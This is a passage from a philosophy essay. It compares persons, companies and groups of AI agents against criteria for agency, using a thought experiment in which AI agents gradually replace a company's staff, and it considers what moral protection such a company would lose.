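Perhaps, then, what matters is simply that a company has members with minds, whatever it borrows from them. We can compare this with the other requirements:

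| What an agent needs | Person | Company | Current AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious mind of its own | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A need to keep itself going, as enactivists require | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Representations and goals that guide what it does | Yes | Yes, on List's view | Possibly |
| Parts that have minds | No | Yes | Probably not |

The last requirement separates companies from AI groups most clearly, but individual people fail it too, because their neurons don't have minds. The enactive requirement may also separate companies from AI groups, but only until someone builds an AI group that has to maintain itself.

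The sceptic can avoid the problem by allowing two ways to be an agent. On this view, a person is an agent because she is conscious, and a company is one because conscious people run it. But the sceptic would then need to explain what the two have in common that makes them both agents. If both have representations and goals that guide their actions, an AI group could have those too.

Suppose a company with 100 employees replaces one of them every week with an AI agent that does the job equally well. The company goes on honouring its guarantees, adjusting its prices and planning new products. After 99 weeks, the only person left is an employee who waters the plants. If a company needs just one member with a mind to be an agent, this company is still an agent because of her, even though she has no part in its decisions.

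If a company is an agent only when its decision-makers have minds, the company stopped being an agent when its last human director left, even though its plans and contracts continued. The sceptic can accept this and say that the company became an imitation of an agent. But customers and competitors could still predict its behaviour from its goals as they did before, so on List's view they would have no reason to stop regarding it as an agent.

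Replacing human staff with AI agents could still make a moral difference. When a company staffed by humans is about to sell a dangerous product, an employee may see that people will get hurt and try to stop the sale. In the National Semiconductor case, two workers tried to stop the cheating, according to a press report that Velasquez cites. If AI agents can't recognise that something is wrong, a company they run loses this protection and might no longer be fit to be held responsible. It would then have lost moral agency but could still pursue goals.

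Whether the members have minds matters most for shared agency. If language models have no intentions, the coding and reviewing agents don't act together, however well their work fits together. But the release team could still be an agent whose parts are not agents, like the one Stapleton and Froese describe.
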